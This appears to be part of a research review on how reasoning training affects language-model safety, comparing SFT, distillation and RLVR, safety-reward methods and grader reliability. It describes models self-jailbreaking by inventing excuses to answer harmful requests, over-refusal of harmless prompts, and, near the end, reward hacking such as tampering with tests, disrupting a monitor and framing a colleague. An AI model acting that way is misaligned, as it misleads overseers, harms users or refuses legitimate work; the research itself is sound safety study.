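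On-policy data deserves more credit for limiting forgetting than the KL penalty or GRPO's scoring of answers. The best evidence is that Iterative-SFT, which uses neither of those, caused little forgetting. But Joshi and colleagues and Piskorz and colleagues found that off-policy training can retain just as much when its steps are small enough. On-policy data is probably just one way to keep a model from changing more than the task requires.

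That conclusion is better supported for general abilities than for refusals. The matched comparisons of SFT and GRPO include safety only as part of an average, and Cho and colleagues' safety results come from models that learned very different amounts. To find out whether RLVR has a safety advantage, researchers would need to train copies of one instruct model with each method on the same problems, tune each method's learning rate, and compare harmful-answer rates at equal gains in capability.

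## Comparisons of released reasoning models with their starting models

Few groups can afford to run a controlled training experiment at the scale of a real release. Many researchers instead download published reasoning models and compare each with an instruct model from the same family. These comparisons cover models that people use, often after much longer training than in a controlled experiment. But the researchers don't choose the training data, the settings or the starting model, so any of these could explain the differences they find.

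Two studies of this kind report some of the largest losses in safety after reasoning training, and both include models trained with reinforcement learning. Yong and Bach found harmful-answer rates under 5% in the starting models and between 60% and 95% in the reasoning models. Kini and colleagues report that safety fell from 80% to 20%. Cho and colleagues measured small changes after RLVR, but much of the apparent conflict comes from how the studies chose their starting models.

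### Models with two training stages

Suppose an instruct model gives harmful answers to 5% of harmful prompts. A developer trains it to imitate another model's chains of thought, which raises the rate to 60%. The developer then uses RLVR, which raises it to 62%. A study that compares only the first and last models will find a rise of 57 points in a model trained with reinforcement learning, although RLVR caused only 2 of them.

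This is a problem for DeepScaleR, one of the models that Kini and colleagues tested. Luo, Tan and colleagues (2025) state in its model card (the description that developers publish with a model), *DeepScaleR 1.5B Preview*, that they started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. DeepSeek had already trained that model to reason by having it imitate R1. Agentica's *DeepCoder 1.5B Preview*, the card for a similar model trained on code, lists the same starting model.

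The table lists the models that the two studies class as products of reinforcement learning.

| Model | Starting point for reinforcement learning | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| DeepCoder-1.5B | DeepSeek's distilled 1.5B model | Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct |
| Nemotron 1.5B | A DeepSeek distilled Qwen model | A Qwen2.5 instruct model |
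| DeepCoder-14B | Not given in the study | Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | Not given in the study | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking switched on | Not given in the study | Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507 |
| UniReason 14B | "Qwen3", version not given | "Qwen3", version not given |

The first three models had learned to reason by imitation before reinforcement learning began. Neither study establishes that the developers of the other four started from the instruct model used for comparison.

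The starting model for the imitation stage is also uncertain. Yong and Bach describe DeepSeek's distilled Qwen model as descended from an instruct model, while Jiang and colleagues list the 32-billion-parameter version as descended from a pretrained one. If Jiang and colleagues are right, the distilled model may never have learned the refusals it seems to have lost.

### Six kinds of behaviour

Kini and colleagues compared 15 models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. Their tests cover six kinds of behaviour:

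- Safety is the share of adversarial harmful prompts, from a set called HADES, that fail to draw a harmful answer.
- Toxicity is the average score that Google's Perspective API gives to the model's continuations of 1,200 prompts.
- Stereotyping is the share of responses to about 3,460 statements that another model judges to be stereotyped.
- In the ethics test, the model has to judge whether the person in a short scenario did something wrong. Refusing to judge is a form of over-refusal.
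- In the privacy test, the prompt contains personal details of several people, and the researchers ask the model to reveal one of them.
- The last test uses news questions from after the model's training data ends, which it should decline to answer.

Here are the averages for each training method. The GRPO figure for privacy comes from averaging the results for individual models.

| Measure | Instruct | SFT | GRPO | Distillation |
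|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety | 80% | not reported | not reported | 20% |
| Toxicity (0 to 100) | 17.7 | 41.9 | 31.4 | 20.3 |
| Stereotyped responses | 4.9% | 4.5% | 14.4% | 10.5% |
| Harmless ethics questions refused | 0.5% | 82.7% | 15.8% | 32.0% |
| Personal details leaked, with examples of refusing | 22.4% | 82.7% | 14.0% | 5.1% |
| Recent news questions declined | 24.5% | 77.4% | 16.7% | 8.2% |

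The fall in safety from 80% to 20% is the difference between instruct models and distilled ones. The study gives no matching figure for the GRPO models, so it doesn't directly test whether RLVR makes models answer harmful requests more often.

The paper's summary chart shows this fall beside a gain in mathematics, but the two results come from different sets of models. The maths scores average one GRPO, one SFT and one distilled model. Most of the chart's losses, including those in ethics and privacy, come from SFT models, yet the SFT model in the maths average solved fewer MATH500 problems than the instruct model (42.4% against 49.8%). The chart therefore doesn't show how much safety a model loses for a given gain in reasoning.

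The SFT and distillation columns also differ less in method than their names suggest. The s1.1 models in the SFT column and the distilled models all learned from DeepSeek-R1's chains of thought, and Yong and Bach class both groups as SFT. Yet average toxicity was 41.9 for the s1.1 models and 20.3 for the distilled models. The training data, its quantity and the starting model evidently matter a great deal even when the method is the same.

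### What the averages hide

Kini and colleagues conclude that GRPO increases toxicity less than SFT, but their instruct average covers five models, and each of the other averages covers a different set. Comparing each reasoning model with its listed instruct baseline gives toxicity increases of 18.0 points for SFT, 21.7 for GRPO and 0.3 for distillation, which makes GRPO look slightly worse than SFT.

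The GRPO figures for stereotyping and refused ethics questions come almost entirely from one model:

| Model | Stereotyped responses | Ethics questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | 43.0% | 46.4% |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 | 0.0% | 0.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, thinking switched on | not tested | 0.7% |
| DeepCoder-14B | 0.2% | not tested |

Kini and colleagues suggest that rewards for reasoning can amplify biased associations, but two of the three models tested gave almost no stereotyped responses under a neutral system message. The rates rose when system messages told the models to ignore content policies. For example, the rate for Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 was 5% when the message named no particular group and 17% when it named one, compared with 0% for the instruct model.

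Some of the refusals on the ethics questions may have been failures to answer in the required form. The smallest s1.1 model refused all of these questions when the prompt contained no worked examples and none when it contained five. A model unwilling to make moral judgements would probably not change so completely. The larger s1.1 models, however, kept refusing when given examples.

### Separating distillation from RLVR

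Average toxicity is also 11 points higher in the GRPO models than in the distilled models, and stereotyping is 4 points higher, but the refusal rate on ethics questions is 16 points lower. This comparison is rough because the four distilled models range from 1.5 to 14 billion parameters and include a Llama model, while two of the three GRPO models in the toxicity average are versions of Qwen3-4B. The study has no distilled version of Qwen3-4B, so it can't show where the high toxicity of those two models came from.

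A better comparison is possible for DeepScaleR, because Kini and colleagues also tested the distilled model it started from:

| Measure | Instruct model | After distillation | After RLVR (DeepScaleR) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 49.8 | 82.8 | 87.2 |
| AIME 2024 | 6.7 | 16.7 | 43.3 |
| Toxicity, neutral system message | 11.9 | 23.3 | 23.6 |
| Toxicity, message forbids toxic text | 10.5 | 18.0 | 18.5 |
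| Stereotyped responses | 16.0% | 39.0% | 43.0% |
| Ethics questions refused | 0.0% | 49.8% | 46.4% |
| Details leaked, no examples | 97.2% | 70.7% | 77.2% |
| Details leaked, with examples of leaking | 96.3% | 40.0% | 50.5% |
| Details leaked, with examples of refusing | 42.2% | 4.6% | 6.4% |

DeepScaleR's toxicity is 11.7 points higher than the instruct model's, and 11.4 of those points were present before RLVR. Of the 27 points of extra stereotyping, 23 were also present before RLVR, as were all of the extra refusals. On two other versions of the stereotyping test, which use system messages that encourage bias, stereotyping rates were slightly lower after RLVR.

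DeepScaleR and DeepCoder-1.5B scored 23.6 and 23.9 for toxicity, close to the 23.3 of the distilled model they both started from. Whatever made that distilled model more toxic is therefore a likelier cause of the increase than GRPO-style training itself. Kini and colleagues attribute the increase to GRPO-style training because DeepCoder learned from code and was still about as toxic as DeepScaleR.

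DeepScaleR is also a better test of RLVR than Cho and colleagues' 32-billion-parameter model, which hardly improved at mathematics. Luo and colleagues trained DeepScaleR on about 40,000 problems. Its accuracy on AIME 2024, averaged over 16 attempts at each problem, rose from 28.8% to 43.1%, while its toxicity barely changed.

Privacy is the main exception. When the prompt contained examples of leaking, DeepScaleR revealed personal details in 50.5% of cases, up from 40.0% for the distilled model. The percentages are consistent with a test of 1,800 questions, so chance is an unlikely explanation. Explicit refusals fell by only 2.5 points, from 7.4% to 4.9%, so most of the 10.5-point rise must have come from questions where the distilled model had neither refused nor given the right details. DeepScaleR may therefore leak more partly because it is better at finding the answer in the prompt.

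The comparison is also limited to one small model and one training run. The distilled model may have had little safe behavior left to lose, and the study doesn't include HADES scores for that model or for DeepScaleR.

### Harmful requests before and after reasoning training

Yong and Bach gave the harmful requests in StrongREJECT to nine reasoning models, with 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and to the models the paper lists as their starting points. The reasoning models had been trained on mathematics, science, puzzles or code, with no harmful data. All nine gave harmful answers to at least 60% of the requests, compared with less than 5% for the listed starting models.

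They list two of the nine, Nemotron and UniReason, as trained only with reinforcement learning, but for Nemotron this describes only the last stage. They also tested a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek distilled model, and its rate was at least 60% too. Nemotron's starting model may therefore have been about as unsafe as Nemotron itself, but they didn't test it.

UniReason could be the best evidence against RLVR in either study. Its developers trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on about 47,000 maths problems, and Yong and Bach mention no imitation stage. However, "Qwen3" could mean either the instruct model or the pretrained one. If the developers started from an instruct model that answered fewer than 5% of harmful prompts, reinforcement learning removed most of its refusals. The pretrained model had no refusal training to lose, so a comparison with it would provide little evidence about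 RLVR.

The 500-token limit on thinking may also have raised the rates, but only for the reasoning models, since the instruct models didn't need to think first. Yong and Bach's low threshold for calling an answer harmful may have raised the rates too. Neither choice is likely to explain a rise of more than 55 points.

### Self-jailbreaking

Yong and Bach describe self-jailbreaking, in which a model identifies a request as illegal or harmful, then generates a justification for helping anyway. These justifications resemble the ones users give to get around a model's refusals. A model that had forgotten its safety tuning might instead answer a harmful request without noting any problem.

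The model most often excuses answering by assuming that the user means well (as a security tester, for example), treating the request as hypothetical, or pointing to some good that might come of answering. Sometimes it assumes that the answer is for teaching or fiction, or speculates that the act might be legal in some circumstances. None of this was in the user's message. Phrases common in these excuses, such as "maybe the user", didn't appear in the training data for s1.1, so the model didn't simply copy them.

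The researchers counted these cases by having GPT-5 read every sentence of the reasoning. They checked its labels against 250 chains of thought labelled by hand. Of the chains GPT-5 flagged, 93.9% contained self-jailbreaking, and it flagged 93.0% of the chains that did. Depending on the model, between 20% and 60% of harmful answers followed at least one self-jailbreaking sentence, so at least 40% of harmful answers in every model must have other causes.

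In more than 85% of the self-jailbreaking cases, the model had correctly reasoned that the request was harmful. When asked directly whether each StrongREJECT prompt was safe, three reasoning models labeled 95–99% of the prompts unsafe. The second result is weaker because every prompt was harmful, so a model that labeled everything unsafe would have scored 100%.

### Do the excuses cause the harmful answers?

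A model might write an excuse after it has already settled on helping. To test whether the excuses have an effect of their own, Yong and Bach looked at the internal activations of s1.1-7B, the numbers that each layer passes to the next. They first found a direction in the activations that corresponds to compliance:

1. They gave Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model s1.1-7B came from, 100 questions from XSTest, such as how to kill a Python process.
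2. Some system messages told it always to help and others told it always to decline.
3. The average difference between its activations in the two cases is the compliance direction.

They found a direction for perceived harmfulness in a similar way, using messages that told the model to classify every request as harmful or every request as harmless. The model's score for each direction measures how strongly its activations point along it.

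The researchers then took 102 chains of thought with self-jailbreaking and measured how the scores changed from the start to the end of the sentence containing the excuse. For comparison, they had the model rewrite that sentence, starting from the point just before it, until GPT-5 no longer classified it as self-jailbreaking.

| Sentence | Change in compliance | Change in perceived harmfulness |
|---|---|---|
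| Original excuse | +3.1 ± 0.8 | −2.9 ± 0.4 |
| Rewritten sentence | −0.2 ± 0.7 | +0.1 ± 0.5 |

Everything before the sentence was the same in both cases, so this is good evidence that the excuses change the model's internal state, but it doesn't show how often they change the answer. Two other experiments give more direct evidence about the answer. Adding to the perceived-harmfulness direction just after an excuse made the model refuse more often, and larger additions produced more refusals. When s1.1-7B's excuses were attached to harmful prompts, the original Qwen model and other safety-tuned models also complied.

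However, s1.1-7B was already inclined to comply before it wrote any reasoning. At the last token of the prompt, its compliance score was strongly positive, while the instruct model's was strongly negative. Training on 50 safety examples reduced this inclination in SAFE-S1.1-7B, which usually refused even though it still often made excuses. The excuses probably push a model further towards an answer that training had already made likely. This fits Ri and colleagues' finding that models tend to decide early.

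The activation experiments used only s1.1-7B, which was trained with SFT. Self-jailbreaking also occurred in Nemotron and UniReason, so it isn't limited to SFT models. But Nemotron could have inherited it from its distilled starting model.

### Thinking at test time and shared neurons

Reasoning models also differ from instruct models in that they write out their thinking before they answer. In *When Thinking Backfires*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of this alone by testing four Qwen3 models with thinking on and off, which kept the weights the same. GPT-4.1 graded the answers to harmful requests from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful.

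| Model | Harmful answers, thinking off | Harmful answers, thinking on | Maths accuracy, off | Maths accuracy, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 15.4% | 22.9% | 8.3% | 35.1% |
| Qwen3-8B | 9.8% | 15.7% | 15.0% | 43.1% |
| Qwen3-32B | 7.6% | 23.1% | 11.7% | 42.9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 7.4% | 14.1% | 41.7% | 42.1% |

Thinking raised the rate of harmful answers by 6 to 15 points, even in the last model, whose maths accuracy hardly changed. Some of the difference between a released reasoning model and an instruct model may therefore come from thinking at test time. But this rise is far smaller than the one Yong and Bach found, so changes in the weights must matter too.

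Yan and colleagues then used SFT to train eight models on worked maths solutions. Training on grade-school problems raised the harmful-answer rate by about 5 points on average. As a control, they trained the models to copy information from similar text instead of reasoning. The average rate didn't change, so exposure to maths text alone did not cause the increase.

They attribute much of the damage to "effort-minimizing" reasoning, such as looking to confirm a first guess or doing only part of what the user asked. GPT-4o-mini rewrote a set of maths solutions in two versions, one with these habits added and one with them removed. Training on the first version raised the harmful-answer rate by an average of 14.9 points, compared with 1.8 for the second, although the solutions were of similar length. Results varied widely between models. Mixtral-8x7B's rate rose by 29 points even with the habits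 removed, while OLMo2-1B's barely changed with either version.

This could matter for RLVR, because a checker that looks only at the final answer gives a lazy solution the same reward as a careful one with the same answer. But these experiments used only SFT, so they don't show whether RLVR makes such behavior more common.

The researchers also looked for parts of the network used for both reasoning and safety. When they switched off the neurons that were most active during refusals, harmful answers rose by 13.3 points and maths accuracy fell by 18.2 points. Switching off the same number of random neurons lowered harmful answers by 2.2 points and maths accuracy by 7.3. This overlap is another reason to doubt proofs that treat each prompt separately, since maths training that changes these neurons can also change refusals. However, the selected neurons may simply be important for many tasks,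 and random neurons would be a weak control for that.

To track the overlap during training, Yan and colleagues combined two measurements on the safety neurons. One, $\delta_{\text{safe}}$, is how much the activations shrink on harmful requests, and the other, $\delta_{\text{math}}$, is how much they grow on maths problems:

$$\text{RAS} = \frac{2\,\delta_{\text{safe}}\,\delta_{\text{math}}}{\delta_{\text{safe}} + \delta_{\text{math}}}$$

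Reciprocal activation shift (RAS) is large only when both changes are large. If both are 0.4, RAS is 0.4, but if they are 0.7 and 0.1, it is only 0.175. Across four models, RAS had an average correlation of 0.65 with the change in harmful answers, compared with 0.23 for KL divergence on the maths task. KL divergence's correlation ranged from −0.80 to 0.89, so it was an unreliable warning sign in these SFT runs. RAS also had a weak correlation, 0.30, on one model, and each correlation seems to rest on only eight checkpoints.

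### How much of the damage comes from RLVR?

The released models are good evidence that reasoning training as a whole often makes models less safe, but much weaker evidence that RLVR does. In both studies, the clearest safety losses are in models trained to imitate chains of thought, and at least three of the models classed as reinforcement learning models had gone through that training first. In the one case where the study tested the model from just before RLVR, most of the safety loss had already occurred.

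The remaining evidence against RLVR comes mainly from UniReason's answers to harmful requests and the toxicity of the two Qwen3-4B models. Both results would be serious if the developers had started from the instruct models used for comparison. The increase in DeepScaleR's leaks of personal details is smaller but easier to attribute to RLVR, because DeepScaleR was compared with its actual starting model.

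For someone choosing a model, it may not matter which training stage made it less safe. Developers often distil first and use RLVR afterwards, and DeepScaleR, which was trained this way, remained nearly as toxic as the distilled model it started from.

Researchers could resolve part of the uncertainty without training new models, because DeepSeek's distilled models are public, as are DeepScaleR and Nemotron. They could run StrongREJECT on each model and its actual starting point, with the same system message and thinking limit, to measure how much the harmful-answer rate changed during reinforcement learning.

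## Rewards that score safety and rewards that can be cheated

RLVR on maths problems affects safety only as a side effect. Rewards affect safety more directly in two situations. In the first, a developer rewards a model for answering harmful requests safely. This is a form of safety tuning, so it may also make the model less capable. In the second, a model finds a way to earn the reward for a task without doing the task, and training reinforces the cheating.

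### How SAVeR² rewards safety

Sun and colleagues designed SAVeR² to make reasoning models safer without weakening their reasoning. They applied it to DeepSeek distilled models with 1.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters and to the full DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion. The training has three stages:

1. In a short warm-up, the model learns by SFT from 100 harmful prompts. Each example answer assesses the request, identifies the harm, refuses and suggests a safe alternative.
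2. The model then answers a large pool of safety and reasoning prompts several times each. The researchers drop the easiest tenth and choose mostly prompts of average difficulty from the rest, because GRPO learns little when every answer to a prompt earns the same reward.
3. Finally, the model trains with GRPO on a mix of harmful prompts and reasoning problems. Programs check the maths and code, and GPT-4o grades the answers to harmful prompts.

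GPT-4o gives each of those answers four scores between 0 and 1, which are added together:

- Safe reasoning: does the chain of thought identify the risks without going into harmful detail?
- Non-maliciousness: are the reasoning and the answer free of harmful content?
- Consistency: does the answer follow from the reasoning?
- Usefulness: does the answer offer safe, constructive advice?

Suppose a user asks for an email that tricks people into revealing their banking details. A model that recognises the fraud, refuses and explains how to spot such emails could score close to 4. A model that drafts the email in its reasoning and then refuses loses points for the reasoning, although a reward based only on the answer would give it full marks.

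The researchers removed some of the scores, one at a time, from the training of the 7-billion-parameter model. Without the non-maliciousness score, the share of WildJailbreak prompts it handled safely fell from 98.4% to 66.4%. Without the consistency score, that share fell only to 93.2%, but the result on a benchmark that also judges the reasoning fell from 78.0 to 47.9.

### Gradient projection

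SAVeR² also changes the training updates themselves. The gradient of a loss is the direction in which changing the weights raises that loss fastest, so training moves the weights the opposite way. Let $g_s$ be the gradient for safety and $g_r$ the gradient for reasoning. A small step of size $\eta$ against $g_s$ changes the reasoning loss by about

$$-\eta\,\langle g_s, g_r\rangle$$

where the angle brackets mean multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding up the results. If this inner product is negative, the safety step makes reasoning worse. SAVeR² then replaces $g_s$ with the nearest vector that doesn't conflict with $g_r$:

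$$\tilde g_s = g_s + c\,g_r, \qquad c = \frac{|\langle g_s, g_r\rangle|}{\|g_r\|^2}$$

For a model with only two weights, take $g_s = (1, -1)$ and $g_r = (0, 2)$. The inner product is 1 × 0 + (−1) × 2 = −2, so the gradients conflict. The squared length of $g_r$ is 4, so $c = 2/4$, which gives

$$\tilde g_s = (1,-1) + \tfrac{2}{4}(0,2) = (1, 0)$$

The projection removes the part of the safety update that would have undone reasoning and keeps the rest.

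The guarantee is only first-order because a gradient describes the slope at the current weights, and the slope changes as the weights move. Suppose the reasoning loss near the current weights is $2y + 3x^2$, where $x$ and $y$ are the changes in the two weights. Its gradient at the starting point is (0, 2), as in the example. With a step size of 0.1, the original safety update moves the weights by (−0.1, 0.1) and raises the reasoning loss by 0.23. The projected update moves them by (−0.1, 0) and raises the loss by 0.03. Halving the step size would cut the projected update's increase to a quarter of that.

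Sun and colleagues prove a bound on the total loss over a whole training run:

$$\text{safety tax} \le \frac{L}{2}\sum_t \eta_t^2\,\|\tilde g_s^t + \beta_1 g_r^t\|^2$$

Here $t$ numbers the training steps, $L$ limits how quickly the slope can change, and $\beta_1$ is the weight on the reasoning gradient. They don't estimate $L$ for a real model, so we can't use the bound to calculate how many benchmark points a model could lose.

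The way SAVeR² selects reasoning problems also weakens the guarantee. To avoid removing too much of the safety gradient, it draws a set of problems at each step, keeps those that conflict least with safety and projects against their average gradient. Suppose the safety gradient is $g_s = (1, -1)$ and two problems have gradients (2, 0) and (0, 2). Only the second problem conflicts with safety. If the method drops it, no projection takes place, and the update harms performance on that problem.

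### Results and over-refusal

The table compares SAVeR² with STAR-1, which uses SFT, and with two reinforcement learning algorithms, PPO and GRPO, used with a single reward for a safe response. The safety score averages eight scores, some of which cover the model's reasoning. The reasoning score averages five benchmarks in maths, coding and general knowledge.

| Model | Measure | Before | STAR-1 | PPO | GRPO | SAVeR² |
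|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | Safety | 31.0 | 78.2 | 78.0 | 79.2 | 82.7 |
| | Reasoning | 45.9 | 43.5 | 44.1 | 44.2 | 47.4 |
| 7B | Safety | 44.0 | 82.8 | 83.5 | 78.7 | 92.8 |
| | Reasoning | 65.5 | 61.5 | 62.1 | 61.8 | 64.8 |
| 14B | Safety | 65.8 | 87.2 | 75.9 | 82.1 | 94.3 |
| | Reasoning | 73.4 | 68.7 | 72.2 | 72.5 | 73.8 |

Plain reinforcement learning lowered the reasoning score in all six cases, by 0.9 to 3.8 points. SAVeR² changed it by between −0.7 and +1.5 points. Solving one more or one fewer AIME problem changes this average by 0.67 points, so the results are consistent with either no safety tax or a small one. The 7-billion-parameter model solved 10 fewer of the 166 problems on one coding benchmark, which could also be chance. Its score on GDPval, a test based on real professional work, hardly changed, from 49.8 to 49.6. The only capability result for the 671-billion-parameter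 model is a drop in its MMLU score from 86.6 to 85.3.

SAVeR² improves on plain GRPO most clearly in the safety of the model's reasoning. On the benchmark that judges reasoning and answers separately, 98.8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's answers were safe with GRPO, but only 27.3% of its reasoning was. With SAVeR², the figures were 98.9% and 77.9%. GRPO's reward in this comparison was a single overall verdict, which evidently did little to make the reasoning safer.

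Over-refusal is a bigger problem than the safety tax. To reduce it, Sun and colleagues added harmless prompts that look harmful, with a reward for recognising that they are harmless and answering them helpfully. These are the results for the 7-billion-parameter model:

| Version | Harmless prompts refused | Harmful prompts handled safely |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 4.7% | 51.7% |
| STAR-1 | 35.0% | 94.3% |
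| SAVeR² without harmless prompts | 47.7% | 99.0% |
| SAVeR² with harmless prompts | 22.3% | 96.0% |

The version with harmless prompts still refuses nearly five times as many harmless requests as the original model. This model's safety scores in the main results match those of the version without harmless prompts, which refuses almost half of the harmless requests. The small safety tax in those results probably belongs to that version too, but the paper doesn't give separate reasoning scores for the two versions.

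### Protecting ordinary tasks with a null space

Niu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating the Safety Alignment Tax with Null-Space Constrained Policy Optimization*, also project the safety gradient, but they fix the protected directions before training starts. Their method, NSPO, relies on the fact that much of a language model consists of layers that multiply an input by a matrix of weights, $W$. The researchers run ordinary tasks through the model and collect the inputs to each layer in a matrix $K$. If a weight change $\Delta$ satisfies $\Delta K = 0$, then

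$$(W + \Delta)K = WK$$

and the layer's output on those inputs stays exactly the same. NSPO removes every part of the safety gradient that would break this condition. What remains lies in the null space of the ordinary tasks, meaning the directions they don't use.

Suppose ordinary tasks only produce the input (1, 0), and the safety gradient for one row of weights is (3, 4). NSPO changes the gradient to (0, 4). This leaves the output for (1, 0) unchanged, because 0 × 1 + 4 × 0 = 0, but can still change the output for a harmful request with the input (0, 1).

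This guarantee is stronger than the one for SAVeR² on the sampled inputs, because it holds for steps of any size, but it doesn't cover other inputs. If a new maths problem produced the input (1, 1), the update would change its output too. Real tasks rarely leave a direction completely unused, so Niu and colleagues count a direction as unused if ordinary tasks use it very little (an eigenvalue below 0.0005). This makes the protection approximate.

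NSPO drops the KL penalty, which Niu and colleagues argue would pull the model back towards its less safe starting point. They tested it on Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using seven safety benchmarks and seven capability benchmarks. In the version published at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, they report better safety than earlier methods with no loss of accuracy in maths, coding or following instructions. For training, NSPO needed only 40% of the examples in a public safety dataset and no large set of ordinary tasks. Neither model was a reasoning model, so the results are little evidence of how NSPO affects long chains of thought.

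### Rewarding recovery from unsafe reasoning

In *Self-ReSET*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) train a model to recover when its reasoning has already become unsafe. A second model reads the chain of thought as the first one writes it and marks the point where it turns unsafe. The researchers save the text up to that point. Later, the model has to continue from one of these saved beginnings, and it earns a reward of 1 if its final answer is safe and 0 otherwise. On harmless prompts, a refusal also earns 0.

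Training uses 1,500 harmful and 1,500 harmless prompts, without a separate set of maths problems or gradient projection. In the table, DAPO is a variant of GRPO trained on the same prompts without the saved beginnings.

| Model and method | Jailbreaks resisted | Harmless prompts answered | MATH500 | AIME 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek distilled 7B, before | 48.1% | 91.2% | 91.0 | 51.9 |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 75.0% | 73.6% | 88.1 | 49.0 |
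| DAPO | 70.5% | 95.2% | 91.2 | 50.2 |
| Self-ReSET | 91.3% | 96.4% | 91.1 | 52.9 |
| Qwen3-8B, before | 56.0% | 98.8% | 91.6 | 60.0 |
| STAR-1 (SFT) | 75.0% | 87.6% | 83.5 | 46.0 |
| DAPO | 82.8% | 98.5% | 91.7 | 60.0 |
| Self-ReSET | 95.1% | 96.4% | 91.8 | 62.3 |

Both kinds of reinforcement learning made the models much safer with no clear loss in maths and little or no extra over-refusal. The maths scores average 16 attempts at each problem, so they are more reliable than scores from a single run through AIME.

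Self-ReSET was less effective against attacks that gradually play down the harm in a request. On one set of these attacks, the distilled 7-billion-parameter model handled none of the prompts safely before training and 23.5% afterwards. The reward also covers only the final answer, so a model can earn the full reward even if its reasoning contains harmful details.

### What removes the safety tax?

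Sun and colleagues' results for plain PPO and GRPO show that reinforcement learning doesn't remove the safety tax by itself. But Self-ReSET and DAPO avoided a measurable loss without gradient projection, so projection isn't always necessary. A likely reason is the training data. Half of the prompts for Self-ReSET and DAPO were harmless, while the plain PPO and GRPO models were rewarded only for safety. The studies also used different algorithms and settings, so this comparison can't confirm this explanation.

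Sun and colleagues tested the parts of SAVeR² separately on the 7-billion-parameter model. Projection requires reasoning problems, so the version without mixed data presumably had no projection either.

| Version | MATH500 | Coding (LiveCodeBench) |
|---|---|---|
| Before safety tuning | 92.8 | 39.8 |
| SAVeR² without mixed data | 90.6 | 30.1 |
| SAVeR² with mixed data, no projection | 90.6 | 32.5 |
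| Full SAVeR² | 93.1 | 33.7 |

Adding reasoning problems to the training mix helped the model solve four more coding problems but made no difference in maths. Adding projection helped it solve two more coding problems and about 12 more maths problems. All of these differences are small enough to be due to chance in a single training run. The full method is also unclear, because the reasoning gradient is added to each update in the paper's main text but not in its pseudocode. If the gradient was included, the model was also training on maths and code throughout its safety training, which could make up for some of the damage.

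The training data is therefore the best-supported explanation. Including harmless prompts or ordinary tasks also limited the damage in several of the SFT experiments described earlier. Projection may help further, but the evidence for it is weaker than the mathematics would lead one to expect.

### Can a language model verify safety?

Sun and colleagues call their safety rewards verifiable, as do Zhang, Zhang and colleagues. In the stricter sense used for RLVR, a verifiable reward comes from a simple deterministic program. If the correct answer is 4, a program that checks for it may reward a lucky guess, but no wording will make it accept 8. A language model that grades answers has to interpret them, so their wording can change the grade.

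People agreed with 90–94% of GPT-4o's scores for SAVeR², with a kappa of 0.78 to 0.87. For each prompt, GPT-4o had guidelines from another language model on what a good response should include or avoid, which reduced its average error from 0.16 to 0.10 on a 0-to-1 scale. These are good results for a safety judge, but reinforcement learning can make a small error rate a larger problem because it reinforces whatever the grader accepts.

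For example, suppose a model answers 80 of 100 harmful requests harmfully, and the grader wrongly approves 10% of those answers. If the grader also approves all 20 safe answers, it rewards 28 answers, 8 of them harmful. If training then makes the model produce only the kinds of answers that were rewarded, in the same proportions, 29% of its answers will be harmful, but the rate measured by the grader will be zero.

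There is no sign that this happened to SAVeR²'s final answers. People labelled a sample and found that all of them were safe. Training with a much weaker grader, Qwen2.5-7B, still raised the 7-billion-parameter model's share of safe responses from 52.6% to 97.5%, close to the 98.7% it reached with GPT-4o as the grader. Qwen2.5-7B itself responded safely to only 72.5% of the same prompts, so recognising a safe answer seems easier than giving one. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that their checks can't rule out systematic errors in the grader.

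### When a model cheats the checker

A checking program can also reward output that doesn't do the task. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes both learned reward models and right-or-wrong checkers as simplified stand-ins for what people want. Reward hacking occurs when a model earns a high reward by exploiting the difference between the stand-in and what people want. For example, a coding model might tamper with the tests so that they pass even though its program doesn't solve the problem. The reward is still verifiable in the strict sense, because a program computes it, but it no longer measures whether the model solved the problem.

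*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic, November 2025) reported that this kind of cheating can affect a model's behaviour elsewhere. According to *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, 2026), the Anthropic researchers taught models about possible cheats, either in the prompt or through additional training documents, and then trained them on coding tasks from Anthropic's own reinforcement learning. The models that learned to cheat also misbehaved in unrelated tests, an effect called emergent misalignment.

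Golechha and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute repeated the experiment with open models. They used two Olmo 3 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two GPT-OSS models from OpenAI, with 20 and 120 billion. The coding problems were so hard that a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved only about 5% of them, but each had three loopholes. In one version, the researchers described the loopholes in the prompt and told the model not to use them. In another, they didn't mention the loopholes in the prompt, but had first trained the model on about 70,000 invented articles and other documents about them.

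With the prompt, all four models learned to cheat under most settings of the KL penalty, despite the instruction. With documents alone, only the Olmo models did. The table shows how often some of the cheating models then misbehaved in four tests. Paired figures come from two training runs.

| Model | Source of knowledge | General questions | Questions about alignment | Disrupting a monitor | Framing a colleague |
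|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | Prompt | 2.1% | 3.0% | 1% | 18% |
| Olmo 32B | Prompt | 1.2% | 3.0% | 7% | 27% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | Prompt | 1.3% | 1.0% | 18% | 4% |
| Olmo 7B | Documents | 2.5%, 3.5% | 5.5%, 7.5% | 4%, 10% | 65%, 39% |
| Olmo 32B | Documents | 2.1%, 2.7% | 1.5%, 1.5% | 9%, 15% | 25%, 15% |

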